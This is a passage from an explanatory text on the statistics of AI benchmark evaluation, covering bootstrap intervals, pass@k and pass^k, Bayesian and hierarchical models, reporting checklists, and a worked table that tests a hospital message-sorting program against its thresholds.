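With a single task, this is the ordinary bootstrap, which does badly with five runs. For the rival program it gives an interval from 0.804 to 0.846, entirely above the threshold, while the t interval runs from 0.792 to 0.860. Averaging over many tasks helps, but for a plain average the bootstrap still understates the variance by a factor of (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of runs per task, however many tasks there are. With three runs per task, a 95% interval is 18% too narrow and contains the true value only about 89% of the time. With ten runs, it is about 5% too narrow.

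Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the ordinary mean and less noisy than the median. But if an agent fails completely on a fifth of its tasks, the interquartile mean leaves out all of those failures, so it is the wrong summary when the threshold is meant to prevent failures.

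### Right at least once, or right every time

For systems whose answers vary, an average doesn't show whether the same tasks succeed each time. Two metrics do. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has c successes in m attempts, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

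which researchers then average over tasks. The second formula is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it is 56 / 252, or 22%.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent therefore solves some tasks reliably and almost never solves others. A stronger agent solved 63.5% in a single attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% in all five.

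The rival program's five scores aren't enough to calculate pass^k. If all five runs covered the same 100 messages, the errors were 19, 16, 21, 14 and 17. Those 87 errors could fall on 87 different messages, leaving only 13 that came out right every time. If most of the errors fell on the same difficult messages, up to 79 could have come out right every time. The average is 0.826 in both cases. To report pass^k, developers have to keep the result for each message.

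The two metrics also suit different uses. Pass@k makes sense when there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as software tests that pick out the working attempt. The hospital has no such check, so a program that is right at least once in five attempts doesn't help it. Pass^k suits a program that handles the same kind of case repeatedly and must not fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST treat reliability as an evaluation goal alongside accuracy.

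Estimating pass^k directly takes at least k attempts per task. With fewer attempts, raising each task's observed success rate to the power k exaggerates reliability. For a task with a true success rate of 0.8, pass^10 is 0.11, but this method gives an average of 0.37 from five attempts.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead fit a mixture of Beta distributions to how success rates vary across tasks and calculate pass^k from the fitted curve. They tested this on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. Given only ten attempts per task, the shortcut's estimate of pass^60 was off by 11.95 points on average, and the fitted curve's by 4.89. They recommend the direct formulas when k is no larger than the number of attempts, because those are more accurate in that range. Their method also gives confidence intervals, which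 were 25 to 30 points wide with 30 tasks and five attempts each. That is too wide to settle most thresholds but fair for so little data.

### The probability that the system exceeds the threshold

A hospital would like to know the probability that the program meets the requirement. Bayesian analysis calculates this by combining the data with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each value was before seeing the data. The standard flat prior treats all true averages as equally plausible, and does the same for all orders of magnitude of the spread between runs. With this prior, the true average follows Student's distribution, centred on 0.826 and scaled by the standard error. The probability that it exceeds 0.80 is one minus the p-value, or 95%.

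The same calculation works for any other value, giving an 87% probability that the true average exceeds 0.81 and a 68% probability that it exceeds 0.82. These three probabilities are easier to use than a verdict, because the hospital can weigh each against the consequences of being wrong.

The probability depends on the prior, however. A flat prior treats an accuracy of 0.30 as no less plausible than 0.81, which nobody at the hospital believes. Suppose that earlier programs of this kind had true averages around 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that a sceptical prior is based on them. If the spread between runs is treated as known, to keep the arithmetic simple, the chance that the rival exceeds 0.80 is 98% under the flat prior and 91% under the sceptical one. The best estimate of its accuracy falls from 0.826 to 0.811. Authors who report such a probability should state the prior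 and show the result under at least one other.

A flat prior also doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. In the company's grid, the 13 cells with p-values below 0.05 are exactly the cells whose probability of exceeding the threshold is above 95%, so reporting probabilities instead of p-values doesn't reduce the chance that the best-looking cell was lucky.

### Pulling noisy cells together

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed a Bayesian answer to that problem in 2012, in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*. Their *hierarchical model* treats the cells of a table as related and estimates how much they truly differ. It then pulls each cell's average towards the average of the group:

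pooled estimate = group average + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (cell average − group average),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true averages and SE is the standard error of a cell. The noisier the cells are compared with their real differences, the harder the pull.

Suppose five prompts average 0.826, 0.810, 0.800, 0.790 and 0.784, each with a standard error of 0.012. The group average is 0.802. The variance of the five numbers is 0.000278, and noise alone accounts for 0.000146 of that, which leaves 0.000132 for τ². Shrinkage therefore keeps about 47% of each prompt's distance from the group average. The estimate for the best prompt falls from 0.826 to 0.813, and the estimate for the worst rises from 0.784 to 0.793. The probability that the best prompt exceeds 0.80 drops from 98% to about 93%, again with the spread taken as known.

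A correction such as Bonferroni raises the standard of evidence without changing the estimates. Pooling does change them, so it also counters the exaggeration that comes from picking the prompt with the best score. It is therefore better for deciding which prompt to develop further and for estimating how well that prompt will perform.

The model assumes that, before the data, nobody had a reason to expect any one prompt to differ from the rest, so it would make no sense to pool accuracy with response times. It also lowers the estimate for a truly exceptional prompt along with those that scored well by luck. Five prompts give a poor estimate of τ. And the method doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of unsuitable programs pass, which a regulator or a hospital's purchasing rule may require. The claim in Gelman and colleagues' title is reasonable for research comparisons, where the size of a difference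 is what matters, but less so for approvals.

Recent evaluations use related models. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) uses a Bayesian *mixed model* to compare methods that predict the time until an event. The model includes a separate baseline for each dataset, so a method tested on harder datasets doesn't look worse for it. For NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, mixed models gave much the same estimates of accuracy on new questions as simple averages did, with narrower intervals. Mixed models rely on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

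A mixed model can also separate variation among answers to the same question from variation between questions. In Keller and colleagues' data, models averaged roughly 83% on both a task about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, answers to the same question were more consistent, but the questions differed more from each other.

Tironi and colleagues use their fitted curve to study prompts as well as tasks. They assume each wording of a prompt has its own success rate and estimate the distribution of those rates from a small part of the full grid of prompts and questions. A developer could read from the curve what share of wordings exceeds the threshold. On one set of benchmarks, with 300 observed answers, the estimated distribution was off by 3.68 points on average, compared with 8.53 for a rival method that used the same data. Their model does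 not account for all the prompts facing the same questions, so a hard batch of questions would lower the whole curve.

### What the rules ask for

Reporting rules ask for much less than this. Joelle Pineau's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks authors to state the exact number of training and evaluation runs and to report results with an average and a measure of variation. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has its own checklist, which reviewers take into account. The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines let authors answer "no" to the question about error bars if they justify it, for example by explaining that more runs would take too much computation.

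According to Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, the 2023 checklist called for error bars or other information about statistical significance, and the 2024 version added that authors should make clear which sources of variation the bars capture. Recht criticizes what he calls "statistics creep" but concedes that checking whether a result is stable is worthwhile. The 2024 addition is the most useful part of the rule, because error bars over training seeds and error bars over test questions support different claims, and readers can't tell them apart by looking.

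The NeurIPS checklist and that of the ACL, the main association for language processing, leave out most of what a threshold test depends on. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares them with 22 recurring concerns about evaluation. Both checklists cover the reliability of statistical tests, but not their parameters, such as the significance level and the sample size needed for adequate power. The paper's review includes 80 papers on evaluation methods from 2022 to 2024, and none of them deals with either topic, though the review didn't aim to be exhaustive.

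NIST's guidance is voluntary, and its 2026 report on statistical models recommends no single formula or significance level. It recommends that evaluators decide whether they are estimating accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on the wider set of similar questions, adopt an explicit statistical model, and disclose its assumptions. The choice between the fixed benchmark and the wider set matters for claims about thresholds, because two AI models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate document about how to run benchmark evaluations.

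Software could enforce practices that checklists only recommend. In Abuah's programming language, TACET, an analyst must declare how the data are grouped before making any claim, and the program blocks tests that ignore the grouping. The analyst also has a limited error budget. Each claim uses half of the remaining budget as its significance level, and a successful claim adds back to the budget.

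The order of the claims therefore matters. In one of Abuah's examples, two claims have p-values of 0.002 and 0.014, and the opening stake is 0.0125. If the stronger claim is tested first, it passes, the refund raises the next stake to 0.019, and the weaker claim passes too. In the other order, only the stronger claim passes.

Abuah applied TACET to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of coding agents, whose 134 entries imply 8,911 claims that one system beats another. Abuah tested them all in an order fixed beforehand, either by rank or by submission date, and none passed. The top and bottom entries may still differ in quality, because an early run of close comparisons uses up the error budget. But the result shows that a full ranking suits the evidence poorly, and that a leaderboard should commit to a few comparisons in advance.

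### A table for a grid

The table below reports the company's grid of five prompts and four metrics in a form that a hospital can use. The scores are invented, but they match the p-values given for the grid earlier. Its caption could read:

> The table shows each prompt's average score in per cent over five runs, with the one-sided 99% lower confidence bound from a t-test in brackets. Each run sorted a new random sample of 1,000 messages. We wrote five prompts, fixed them before these runs, and report all five. We claim that at least one prompt exceeds all four requirements. A prompt passes if each of its four bounds is above the corresponding requirement. This rule keeps the chance of passing any unsuitable prompt at or below 5%. The adjusted p-value is the largest of the prompt's four p-values multiplied by five, capped at 1.

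| Prompt | Urgent messages caught (required: 90) | Routine messages cleared (required: 75) | Accuracy in Spanish (required: 80) | Sorted in time (required: 95) | Adjusted p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.1 (89.1) | 75.9 (72.2) | 85.4 (81.3) | 96.0 (94.1) | 1 | Not shown |
| B | 94.2 (91.5) | 79.0 (75.3) | 86.5 (83.1) | 96.7 (95.2) | 0.040 | Passes |
| C | 96.1 (93.1) | 75.5 (71.0) | 83.0 (79.3) | 95.8 (93.6) | 1 | Not shown |
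| D | 92.1 (88.7) | 78.0 (74.6) | 83.2 (79.1) | 96.2 (94.3) | 0.205 | Not shown |
| E | 90.1 (86.4) | 77.5 (74.5) | 81.9 (77.5) | 95.4 (93.5) | 1 | Not shown |

All 20 averages are above their requirements, so a table of averages alone would make every prompt look acceptable. The verdict is worded "not shown" because prompt D may well meet all four requirements, but five runs are too few to establish it. The table has no bold type because the usual style would put the highest score for urgent messages in bold, drawing readers to prompt C, whose evidence on routine messages is among the weakest.

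A hospital with different requirements can reuse the bounds. Prompt B still qualifies if the hospital needs 83% accuracy in Spanish, but not if it needs 76% of routine messages cleared, even though B clears 79.0% on average.

A note under the table should state one restriction on the bounds. Each is set at the 99% level, which allows for choosing among five prompts on one metric. A reader who searches all 20 cells for the most impressive bound needs a stricter one, 5.60 standard errors below the average instead of 3.75. The company should also publish the 100 individual scores so that readers can calculate the stricter bound and check the others.
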